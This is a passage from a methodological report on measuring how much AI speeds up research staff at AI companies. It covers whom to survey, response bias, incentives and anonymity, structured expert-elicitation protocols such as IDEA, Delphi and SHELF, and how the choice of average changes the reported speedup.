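- **Recalling:** the person mentions one impressive project and forgets the rest of the month.
- **Computing:** the person goes through last month's tasks and multiplies each by its speedup, which answers a different question.
- **Reporting:** "I got about 1.4, but everyone says it's at least 2."

People can often describe how they reached a number. Svenson and colleagues asked students to write down their reasoning after answering. The answers matched the stated method for all twelve students who said they had compared ratios and for seven of the ten who said they had compared differences. Survey designers can use such accounts to find misleading phrases, but not to prove that an estimate is right.

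The designer then revises the wording and tests it on new people until the interviews reveal no new misunderstandings. If two versions still seem equally good, each should go to a random half of the respondents. The company should publish both medians, because the difference between them roughly shows how much the wording alone can change the result.

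## Choosing whom to ask

Respondents can only report on work they see. A researcher knows what they did last month but little about delays in other teams, while an executive may know what the company delivered but not how long any task took. The table compares the people a designer could ask.

| Respondents | What they know | What they miss | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI companies | Their own work with the newest models, including unreleased ones | Delays elsewhere in the company | Too high |
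| Other programmers and academics | Their own work with public models | How much AI companies' research depends on compute | Too high for their own work, uncertain as a guide to AI companies |
| Managers | What a whole team delivers and what its AI costs | How long individual tasks take | Unclear |
| People who study productivity | Records of many people's work, and how self-reports go wrong | Gains that leave no record, such as better ideas | Unclear, perhaps too low |
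| Trained forecasters | How often confident predictions fail | Daily research with AI | Too low about AI progress so far |

The last column is partly guesswork, because few studies have compared these people's answers with measured results.

### Researchers, programmers and academics

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps with their own work. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey and an experiment on the same people and the same measure, so the size of the error at an AI company is unknown.

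Staff at AI companies may also judge a new model too early. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about the 4x figure observed that people who have just received a model tend to think of tasks that used to fill their week and now go quickly, and haven't yet noticed the slower tasks that now hold them up. A designer should therefore ask people who have used the model for at least a few weeks, and record how long each has had it.

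In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's survey, one of the group's forecasters predicted that respondents who are not frontier AI researchers would generally report higher speedups. The forecaster reasoned that their work needs less compute, and sometimes starts from scratch or takes less expertise, and wanted frontier researchers' answers to count by far the most.

The point about compute applies more to research progress than to labor. Suppose AI doubles the effective speed of two researchers. The first spends much of the time waiting for experiments, so the elasticity of progress with respect to labor is 0.55. The second mostly writes software and has an elasticity of 0.9. Progress is then 1.46 times as fast for the first and 1.87 times as fast for the second, although both have a labor multiplier of 2.

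The evidence is mixed. In METR's 2026 survey, people at startups reported larger gains in value, which fits the prediction if startups have more new code. It also fits that the developers whom AI slowed down were working on mature projects they had known for five years on average. But Anthropic's staff reported a larger speedup than METR's respondents did in the same spring, about 4x compared with 3x. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and answered a different question. A fair test would ask both groups the same question about research progress at the same time. METR would like to see its survey repeated inside the major AI companies, which would at least show whether their staff report larger gains in value.

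Academics and company researchers also differ in what they expect from AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. The academics were more skeptical that AI research could speed up explosively. Some participants said this was because "deep believers" often leave academia for AI companies. Others said that companies need to impress investors, while academics risk their reputations by talking about such scenarios. These differences don't show how much AI helps either group today, since a professor who doubts that an explosion is coming can still save hours every week by using AI. But the result of a survey that combines the two groups will depend on the proportion of each, so designers should publish each group's answers separately.

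### Who answered METR's survey

Of the 349 people who answered METR's survey, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. METR used a *convenience sample*, meaning people it could easily reach. It found them through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, its own staff and their professional contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of participants, on average $200 each.

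When only 2% of people respond, a gap of a few percentage points between groups' response rates can distort the result. Suppose METR had emailed 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 get a 3x gain from AI and 8,000 get 1.3x. If 5% of the first group reply but only 1.25% of the second, each group supplies 100 answers. The overall response rate is 2%, and the mean answer is 2.15x, although the true mean is 1.64x. METR acknowledges that people who finish a long survey about AI may have thought unusually hard about the subject or have unusual views.

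Selection can also bias estimates downward. In its later experiment, METR found that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do some of their tasks without AI. These developers probably gained the most from AI, so the measured speedup was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes changed who took part. A survey is less likely to deter AI enthusiasts, because it takes only their time and doesn't require them to work without AI.

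People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or used the coding agents Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value. Practice may make AI more useful, but people who benefit more from AI also have more reason to use it.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They know that people tend to overestimate AI's help, and corrected their answers towards the truth.
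- They know this and corrected too far.
- They do different tasks from other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to tasks on which AI would add the most value.

METR leans weakly towards the first. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) shows that some METR staff do have tasks on which AI saves a lot of time. But the author treats its figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gains are substantially lower, so the paper does not settle the matter.

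Another possible reason other respondents gave higher answers is that their less enthusiastic colleagues didn't reply. The response rate was far higher among METR's staff and their contacts than among strangers, so the respondents from METR probably included more people with no special enthusiasm for AI.

A designer could test some of these explanations by showing METR's finding about overestimates to a random half of respondents and measuring how much it lowers their answers. But only an outside measurement could show whether the lower answers were more accurate.

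### Managers and people who study productivity

METR recommends that AI companies prioritize managers or productivity researchers over individual staff when asking about the gain in value among employees, because they are closer to being experts on whether spending on AI tools pays off. One argument for asking them first is that the average of individual speedups is not the same as the organization's speedup.

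Suppose 30 people work in three equal teams. One team codes experiments, another runs them and the third analyzes the results, and each team can handle ten experiments a week. AI then makes the coders four times as fast but doesn't speed up anyone else. If all 30 people correctly reported their own speedup, the average would be 2x, but the company would still complete only ten experiments a week because the other two teams can't handle more. If it moved about two thirds of the coders into those teams, it could complete about 13, a speedup of 1.33x.

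Commenters on Redwood Research's post raised this objection to the 4x figure. One replied that the whole company could gain more than the strict calculation allows, because doing more of the fast work can partly replace some of the slow work. Another accepted the objection but doubted that it was the main reason Anthropic's overall gain was smaller than 4x. Either way, a survey that overrepresents coders will overstate the company's gain, so the designer should at least publish results by team. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also recommends comparing teams, but to see whether AI speeds up safety research less than the work of making models more capable.

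Managers can see work pile up between teams. But they see only what employees show them, and they may be biased if they approved the spending on AI. In the AI Futures discussion, one participant cited the head of an 80-person engineering company as saying that engineering was no longer a bottleneck. Another replied that the leaders of many software companies would say something similar, especially to anyone who might talk to their board or investors.

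However, senior people do not always give higher numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the speedup from coding models at 15–20%, as a commenter on Redwood Research's post pointed out. The 16 Anthropic staff surveyed around that time had reported a median gain of 100%, or 2x. Amodei spoke of a "total factor speed up", which may mean something closer to overall progress. A 2x labor multiplier becomes an overall multiplier of about 1.15x if labor's elasticity is 0.3, and 1.31x on Greenblatt's central assumptions. So Amodei may have agreed with the staff about labor, or he may have thought their estimate was too high.

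Surveys of executives elsewhere give much smaller figures, but their firms are a poor guide to a company whose engineers use AI agents all day. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, US finance executives reported that investment in AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, and expected 3.0% in 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and planned to invest only $35,000 in AI in 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI at all.

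Productivity researchers inside an AI company know the typical errors and can compare staff reports with records of code, experiments and AI use. METR's staff are the most similar group in the survey, and they gave the lowest answers. If AI companies follow METR's advice, their published figures may fall. METR doesn't know whether its staff corrected their answers by the right amount or by too much, so the lower figures may not be more accurate.

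### What trained forecasters add

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies predictions, ran a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 *superforecasters*. Superforecasters are people who have predicted unusually accurately, for example by finishing in the top 2% of a US government-sponsored forecasting tournament. The experts had experience in AI research or forecasting AI progress. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the eight do not represent AI experts in general.

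The main question was about *effective compute*, a single measure that combines larger training runs and better methods. Anthropic gives the example of a ninefold increase in a year. The organizers asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace.

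They then asked *conditional* questions about how likely the acceleration would be if AI reached a certain level of ability. The answers show which evidence would change people's minds.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more skeptical |

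The figures in the first two rows are medians. METR concludes that results on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement, but nearly all the change in the medians came from the superforecasters. The experts seem to have learned almost nothing from the same hypothetical evidence. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from AI beating humans on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many already expected that to happen by 2027.

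The groups differed most about the consequences. The organizers asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy consumption within a year and a disaster as deadly as COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that progress had tripled, or even increased tenfold, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a tripling to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. So the two groups were partly answering different questions, even though the organizers had defined the terms at length. The groups had only 8 and 10 respondents, so one or two people could shift a median considerably.

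Later panels suggest that both groups underestimate AI's progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and reach 33% only by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one subset of those problems. When the groups disagreed in that survey, the experts tended to expect more progress. But in the institute's 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

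People seem to overestimate how much AI helps them and underestimate how fast it will improve. These errors run in opposite directions, so designers should not apply a correction for one to answers about the other. They also should not screen respondents by general views on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

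Superforecasters do not work in AI laboratories, so there is little reason to ask them how much AI speeds up research there now. They are more useful for predicting the results of a future survey or the effects of a given speedup.

### An informed panel or a representative sample

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, would most like to hear from employees who clearly understand the different kinds of speedup and are interested in forecasting. He cares much more about their views than about an unbiased sample. The AI Futures Project's experience supports him, because at least two of its handful of respondents seemed not to understand the difference between faster labor and faster progress, and random sampling would not correct that misunderstanding.

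Standard survey practice starts with a defined population, such as everyone on the technical staff on a certain date. The organizer invites all of them or a random sample, and publishes how many answered. Readers can then work out how much the missing answers could change the result. If 400 of 500 employees answer with a mean of 2x, and the other 100 get no benefit at all, the mean for all 500 is still 1.8x. With a 2% response rate, the missing answers could change the mean too much for this calculation to be useful.

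*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a company that came closer to this standard than METR could. The company invited employees through an internal post, offered no payment and specifically encouraged AI skeptics to take part. The 412 respondents made up 15.8% of employees. Three percent of them used none of the AI tools the company pays for, about the same share as in the rest of the company. This offers some reassurance that the survey did not attract only users, although enthusiasts may still have been more likely to answer than reluctant users. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) recruited scientists who program through mailing lists and asked those who did not regularly use AI why not. Speedup surveys should also include people who do not regularly use AI, because they lower a company's true average speedup.

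Greenblatt's panel has the opposite weakness, because employees who follow AI forecasting have probably read the same posts and estimates. Ten of them may give far fewer than ten independent opinions. They also know which answer would support their own forecast. Whoever picks the panel can influence the result unintentionally.

The best choice of respondents depends on the quantity being measured. For the typical gain in the value of people's work, a company should invite its whole technical staff, or a random sample, and use the comprehension check to identify those who understood the question. It can then publish one result for everyone and another for those who passed. That gives Greenblatt most of what he wants and still shows how many people were left out. For the company's serial labor multiplier, a random employee is a poor judge, so the designer should choose perhaps 15 managers and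 productivity researchers from different teams, and list them before anyone answers. A good way to widen such a panel is to ask participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, as Field and colleagues did.

Companies that repeat the survey must also avoid tiring out their staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates staff surveys as highly feasible and names response rates and survey fatigue as the main challenge. A company with 600 technical staff could invite a different random third each time. It might also keep a small group who answer every time, so that it can still track some individuals across rounds.

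### Incentives, anonymity and outside organizers

Employees of an AI company have reasons to report a large speedup. They help build the product, and those who own shares benefit if outsiders think it is powerful. Reporting a small gain may also look like a failure to keep up. A participant in the AI Futures discussion described a manager who dismissed 30 developers for adopting AI too slowly, though another participant found this hard to believe. Employees also have reasons to report a small speedup, since a large one could trigger costly safeguards or suggest that the company needs fewer people. The net bias is unclear, so a survey designer can't simply subtract it from the answers.

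Anonymity weakens the personal motives, and many employees value it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of people who signed a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) withheld their names. Signing a political statement is riskier than estimating a productivity gain, but an estimate can also become sensitive when a safety decision depends on it.

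Anthropic could identify the 16 staff who assessed Claude Opus 4.6, and it directly messaged the five whose answers implied higher risk. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold. Even a polite follow-up biases the result if it goes only to people whose answers lean one way, because it corrects mistakes in one direction and leaves mistakes in the other uncorrected. An organizer who needs to clarify answers should also contact a random selection of respondents.

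Anthropic ran its 130-person poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In such a poll, the organizer should hide names and running totals so that people can't see how their colleagues voted before they answer. Removing names may not be enough in a small survey, because a person's team and job title can identify them. A company can avoid this by not publishing results for subgroups of fewer than about ten people. To compare each person's answers over time, respondents can use codes that the company cannot trace to them.

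An outside organization can hold those codes, which is one argument for letting it run the survey. It can also ask the same question at every company and has less to gain from a particular answer. But it needs the company's permission to reach the staff, which gives the company influence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions and allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a review. For a survey, the two sides should agree beforehand that the organizer will publish the wording, response rate and spread of answers, whatever the results.

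### How many people to ask

People's answers tend to differ by ratios, so the uncertainty in their geometric mean is also a ratio. If respondents are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from the mean divided by k to the mean multiplied by k, where

k = exp(t × s / √n)

Here n is the number of respondents, s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of their answers, and t is a number from statistical tables, close to 2 unless the sample is very small. The answers from 16 Anthropic staff ranged from 1.3x to 8x, which suggests an s of about 0.5. With that spread and a geometric mean of 2x, the intervals would be as follows.

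| Respondents | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9x to 4.4x |
| 16 | 1.5x to 2.6x |
| 130 | 1.8x to 2.2x |
| 349 | 1.9x to 2.1x |

A survey of four people can't show whether AI helps at all, and a survey of 16 can't distinguish 1.6x from 2.5x. After about 100 respondents, each further one adds little, because halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many people. Comparing teams requires enough people in each team. METR's survey had 48 founders and managers, and with that many respondents k is still about 1.16.

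The intervals account only for random variation in who was sampled. If all 130 respondents overstate their gain by 20%, the true value of 1.67x lies outside the interval, and surveying another thousand people would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A company that already has 130 answers should put its remaining effort into reaching the colleagues who ignored the invitation.

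## Running the elicitation and combining the answers

The simplest way to run a survey is to send everyone a form and average the answers. This is usually enough to find the typical gain across a whole technical staff. It works less well for a company's serial labor multiplier, where a panel of about 15 people has to judge something none of them sees completely. One panelist may know that experiments now wait longer for chips, and another that a team has stopped hiring. With only a form, they can't share what they know or discover that they read the question differently.

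### Two private estimates with a discussion in between

Conservation scientists also sometimes need a number that nobody has measured, and some of them use the IDEA protocol ("Investigate", "Discuss", "Estimate" and "Aggregate"). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes each step, and an AI company could follow them like this.

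A coordinator holds a call with the panel to explain the procedure and go through the wording of the question. From then until the discussion, panelists may consult any source and anyone except each other. The coordinator should hold back earlier survey results for now, because they could anchor panelists' first estimates.

Each panelist then has about two weeks to send in a private estimate, with reasons, under a code name. An analyst looks for clerical errors, such as a number in the wrong box, and checks them with the panelist. Everyone then receives a chart of all the estimates, along with the reasons.

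In the discussion, a facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the panel does not have to agree. For example, two panelists may find that they gave different numbers only because one was imagining extra staff and the other faster staff. Afterwards, each panelist makes a new private estimate, and the analyst averages the estimates. Once the questions are ready, the process takes two to six weeks.

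One of the guide's examples shows how the discussion can correct an outlier. A group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on a stretch of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the best guesses were 0.5 or less, but the remaining one raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion the mean fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. If the analyst had deleted the outlier instead, nobody would have learned whether that person had made a mistake or knew something the others didn't. At an AI company, the one panelist who answers 8x may be the only one whose team uses an unreleased model.

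*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the whole procedure. The researchers divided 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef into eight random groups and asked about 14 quantities, such as water temperatures, that monitoring programs would soon measure. In the second round, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three quarters of the participants. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted who would do well. Averaging all 58 people who completed both rounds worked no better than averaging a typical group of five to nine, so a company gains little from a panel much larger than 15.

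The second round helped less than the averaging did. The typical participant changed their best guess on only 3 of the 13 questions that the researchers could score, and about two thirds of those changes were improvements. In the typical group, 52% of the changes to the average moved it closer to the truth. No group revised its estimates without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. After the first round, 18 of the 76 participants dropped out. At that rate, a company that wants 15 complete sets of answers would need to start with about 20 people.

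Neither step removes an error that everyone on the panel shares, and a discussion could even make them more confident in it.

### Asking for a range

A single number does not show how sure a panelist is. The IDEA protocol therefore uses a four-step question from Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. For a serial labor multiplier, it could read:

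> Imagine that for the past six months nobody at your company had chatbots, coding assistants or AI agents to help with their work, but everyone did everything X times as fast. The staff, the computing power and the AI used inside model training were the same as now. At what X would the company have been as productive as it is today?
>
> 1. Realistically, what is the lowest that X could be?
> 2. Realistically, what is the highest that X could be?
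> 3. What is your best guess?
> 4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true X lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the extremes before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The confidence scale in the last step starts at 50% because an expert who chose a lower number would be saying that the truth is more likely to lie outside their range than inside it, which is rarely what people mean.

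People don't adjust their ranges much to suit the percentage they are given, which is a problem with asking everyone for a range they are 95% sure of. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a small experiment in which people estimated the longest time a drive to the airport might take. People who first had to give a limit they were 95% confident in said about 90 minutes on average, as did people who first had to give a limit they were "almost sure" of.

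Panelists will state different levels of confidence, so the analyst stretches or shrinks each range to a common level, usually 80%. The guide's formula is:

adjusted lowest = best − (best − lowest) × 80 / confidence

adjusted highest = best + (highest − best) × 80 / confidence

This can fail for multipliers. If someone's best guess is 3x and they are 50% confident in a range of 1x to 6x, the adjusted range runs from −0.2x to 7.8x, and a negative multiplier is meaningless. It is better to stretch the ratios:

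adjusted lowest = best × (lowest / best)^(80 / confidence)

adjusted highest = best × (highest / best)^(80 / confidence)

The range then runs from 0.52x to 9.1x. The panelist may well find this absurd, since it allows for AI nearly halving the company's speed. They should see the adjusted range before the second round so they can correct it.

Even with the four-step question, ranges tend to be too narrow. In three studies with epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, a clear improvement on earlier research. Two studies directly compared the four-step question with a three-step question, which sets the confidence level in advance. The four-step question seemed to reduce overconfidence, but the benefit could have been anything from negligible to large.

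### Delphi and SHELF

The IDEA protocol is a version of an older procedure called Delphi. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is also widely used. All three start with private estimates.

| Procedure | Who talks to whom | Must the panel agree? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Panelists see a summary of each other's answers but usually never meet | No | Average of the last private estimates |
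| IDEA | Panelists discuss their answers with a facilitator | No | Average of the second private estimates |
| SHELF | Panelists meet, ideally in person, with a facilitator | Yes | A range of probabilities that the group settles on |

In a SHELF workshop, the panel reviews a dossier of evidence before anyone makes an estimate. Each person then writes down a plausible range, a median, and the quartiles, which divide the range into four parts they consider equally likely. The facilitator reveals these judgments, and the panel discusses them. The panel then agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up their own opinion.

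A facilitated workshop takes time. O'Hagan describes one in which five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people over 85 would have in 2035. Training, a practice question and a review of the evidence took all morning, and the panel reached the real question at 14:15. The workshop also depends on the facilitator, who has to draw out quiet people and restrain forceful ones. However, the SHELF website suggests that an untrained facilitator can do a competent job by following its documents carefully.

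In tests, structured procedures have tended to be more accurate than informal ones. In their review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary group discussions in five studies and less accurate in one. But the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured procedures, and most laboratory versions of Delphi differed from real panels in important ways.

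SHELF has one small direct test in its favor. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three neurology experts questions with known answers. SHELF did better than both an equally weighted average and an average that gave more weight to experts with better test results. All three methods did better than the individual experts. This is weak evidence because only three experts took part. O'Hagan, who helped develop SHELF and prefers it, still says that nobody can call one procedure the best, because nobody has randomly assigned enough real experts to different ones.

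An AI company should probably choose IDEA over SHELF because junior panelists may defer to senior ones. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who will naturally defer to another panelist, but that is hard to avoid when the panel consists of managers from one company, some of whom may report to others. With IDEA, panelists give their final estimates privately, so they can hear a senior colleague's view and still disagree with it.

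### Forms and interviews

A web form can reach hundreds of people with identical wording and hide their names from the organizer. An interviewer can ask for reasons and notice when someone has misunderstood a question, but can also steer the answers and has time for only a few people.

Holding follow-up conversations in some surveys but not others can make their results impossible to compare. After such conversations about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Of the 18 staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, one thought it already could and four saw a 50% chance that it could within three months. Anthropic suspected that conversations would have lowered these numbers too, but did not hold any. The published count therefore rose from zero to five, although the shares before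 any conversations were almost the same, at five of 16 and five of 18. Organizers who hold follow-up conversations should publish the answers from before and after them.

Interviews are most useful for finding out where an estimate comes from. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each researcher started with one of their own projects that had lasted at least a month. They then imagined that 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, had joined the company. In this scenario, compute for research would keep growing as before, with enough extra to run the copies.

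The interviewer asked how long the project would have taken, what would have held it up, and whether the copies could have got around those obstacles. After these questions, the researchers estimated the effect on general AI progress by saying how quickly the company would make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. The second column shows the speedup on the project, and the third shows the speedup in general progress.

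| Researcher | Own project | AI progress in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 1.5x for 3 years' progress, 2x to 2.5x for 10, 3x for 30 |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x for 5 years' progress |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | 20x for 60 years' progress |
| 4 | 10x | 10x for 3 years' progress, 2.5x to 3.3x for 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x for 3 years' progress, 5x to 10x for 10 |

Forethought summarizes these answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times, which leaves out a disagreement about how the speedup would change over a longer period. Researcher 4 expected it to shrink, perhaps as compute ran short, while researcher 5 expected it to grow. Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run, which explains why 900 times as much thinking would bring such modest gains. On Greenblatt's central assumptions, a 30x serial speedup alone would make overall progress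 about 4.7 times as fast, roughly in the middle of the researchers' answers.

The researchers came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks these researchers best represent people who expect fairly fast progress. Asking about a real project is still worth copying, because it reminds people of delays they would forget if they thought about "research" in general. To measure today's speedup, an interviewer can ask how long each stage of the last project the person finished would have taken without AI. People who can choose the project may pick one where AI was especially helpful. These answers measure only speed, so the interviewer also has to ask how much the project was worth.

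Owen (2024) asked eight researchers more open-ended questions for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Two predicted that within five years AI agents would write and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The optimists were closer to the truth, since Anthropic's staff reported a median gain of 100% less than two years later.

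Owen also showed them sample tasks and asked what would change if AI could do them. One task was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version and test the result. A researcher who had spent at least a month on such work said that AI able to do this task would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. These two could agree about what AI can do and still report very different speedups because their jobs differ, and a form that asks only for a multiplier would not reveal why their answers differed.

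A company can use both methods, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it combined its staff survey with interviews and Claude Code usage data. People should give their number on the form before the interview, so that the interviewer can't influence it.

### Four averages of the same answers

Suppose seven people answer 1.1x, 1.2x, 1.3x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 8x. Depending on the type of average the organizer chooses, the reported result can range from 1.5x (the median) to 2.59x (the arithmetic mean). The last column shows the averages if the person who meant 8 types 80 by mistake.

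| Average | Result | With the typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Harmonic mean | 1.69x | 1.74x |
| Geometric mean | 1.99x | 2.76x |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.59x | 12.9x |

The *arithmetic mean*, the ordinary average, is right if all seven people would produce the same amount without AI and their output adds up. If each produces one unit a month without AI, together they produce 7 units without it and 1.1 + 1.2 + … + 8 = 18.1 units with it, or 2.59 times as much. The person with the 8x gain produces 44% of the total with AI, so an exaggeration by that person could raise the mean substantially.

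The *harmonic mean* is one divided by the average of the reciprocals (1/1.1, 1/1.2 and so on). It is right if all seven produce the same amount with AI. If each produces one unit with AI, they would produce 4.14 units in total without it, and 7/4.14 is 1.69. The harmonic mean also gives the overall speedup of a project with seven consecutive steps that took equally long before AI, if each of the seven speedups applies to one step.

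An organizer can switch between these two averages by rewording the question, without noticing the change. If the seven people answer the months question, their answers (1.1 months, 1.2 months and so on) average 2.59 months. If they instead estimate what fraction of their value they could still produce without AI, the equivalent answers average 0.59, which implies 1.69x. METR largely avoided this problem by reporting medians.

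The *geometric mean* suits a panel whose members are all estimating the same number, such as the company's serial labor multiplier, if they are as likely to guess twice the true value as half of it. It also gives the same result whether people answer in months or in fractions. The arithmetic mean is too high for such a panel, because when the truth is 2x, an answer of 4x raises it more than an answer of 1x lowers it. In that example, if the answers vary about as much as those of the 16 Anthropic staff, the arithmetic mean will be around 2.27x.

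The *median* describes the typical respondent and needs the fewest assumptions. It is the best choice for a large staff survey in which a few people may have misunderstood the question. But it doesn't reflect the size of the largest gains. If the three highest answers were all 20x, the median would still be 1.5x.

A panel should report the geometric mean with the median beside it, and a staff survey should report the median. Staff may give different answers because AI really does help some of them more than others. The arithmetic mean would then show how much the company's output has grown, but only if that output is the sum of what each person produces. It often isn't, because work piles up at the steps where AI helps least.

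### Averaging before or after the conversion

Converting a labor multiplier into an overall progress multiplier shrinks large answers more than small ones. Under Greenblatt's central assumptions, 1.5x becomes 1.17x and 8x becomes 2.43x. Averaging the answers before converting them therefore gives a different result than converting them first.

| Average | Average first, then convert | Convert each answer, then average |
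|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.17x | 1.17x |
| Harmonic mean | 1.22x | 1.28x |
| Geometric mean | 1.31x | 1.32x |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.46x | 1.38x |

If the panelists are all estimating one company's multiplier, the analyst should average their answers before converting, because the company has only one true multiplier. A forecaster who treats the seven answers as equally likely possibilities and wants the expected speedup of progress should instead convert each answer and then take the arithmetic mean, which gives 1.38x. The analyst also has to convert first if panelists supplied their own elasticities, since each panelist's labor figure should be paired with that panelist's own view of how much compute matters.

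### Comparing two models

Comparing different kinds of average can mislead, as happened with Anthropic's surveys. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the range of the 16 answers, their median of 2x and their arithmetic mean of 2.52x. For Mythos Preview, it published only a geometric mean of about 4x. An online commenter divided the geometric mean of 4 by the arithmetic mean of 2.52 and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity.

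The ratio of 1.59 divides a geometric mean of 4x by an arithmetic mean for Opus 4.6, and an arithmetic mean is always at least as high as the geometric mean of the same answers. Anthropic did not publish the geometric mean for Opus 4.6, but it must have been between about 2.0x and 2.3x to fit the published range, mean and median. Dividing 4 by those figures gives a ratio of 1.7 to 2.0.

Even the corrected ratio does not measure the gain between the models. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview figure only as "on the order of 4×", and if it was 3.5× or 4.5×, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.2. The respondents may have differed too. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff, and got lower estimates than in its earlier surveys of "superusers". It did not say how it chose the staff who assessed Mythos Preview. The baselines may also have differed,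 since the published summary specifies "zero AI assistance" for Mythos Preview but gives no baseline for Opus 4.6.

To compare two models, a company should ask the same people about both on the same form, divide each person's answer for one model by their answer for the other, and take the geometric mean of the ratios. The Opus 4.6 survey asked people for only a rough comparison of models. Nobody thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the step before it, which ranks the two steps but does not show how large either was.

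### Showing the spread

Anthropic said that the answers about Mythos Preview varied widely but gave no range. A geometric mean of 4x could come from a staff who nearly all answered 4x, or from one in which half answered 2x and half answered 8x. In the second case, AI may have greatly changed a few kinds of work and barely affected many others, and the average would not show this.

If the survey is large enough to protect people's identities, the organizer should publish every answer as a dot on a chart. The chart needs a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 2x to 4x is as long as the step from 4x to 8x. Otherwise one high answer will crowd the others together at one end. A table can show the spread with the quartiles and the lowest and highest answers. For the seven answers above, the quartiles are 1.2x and 3x.

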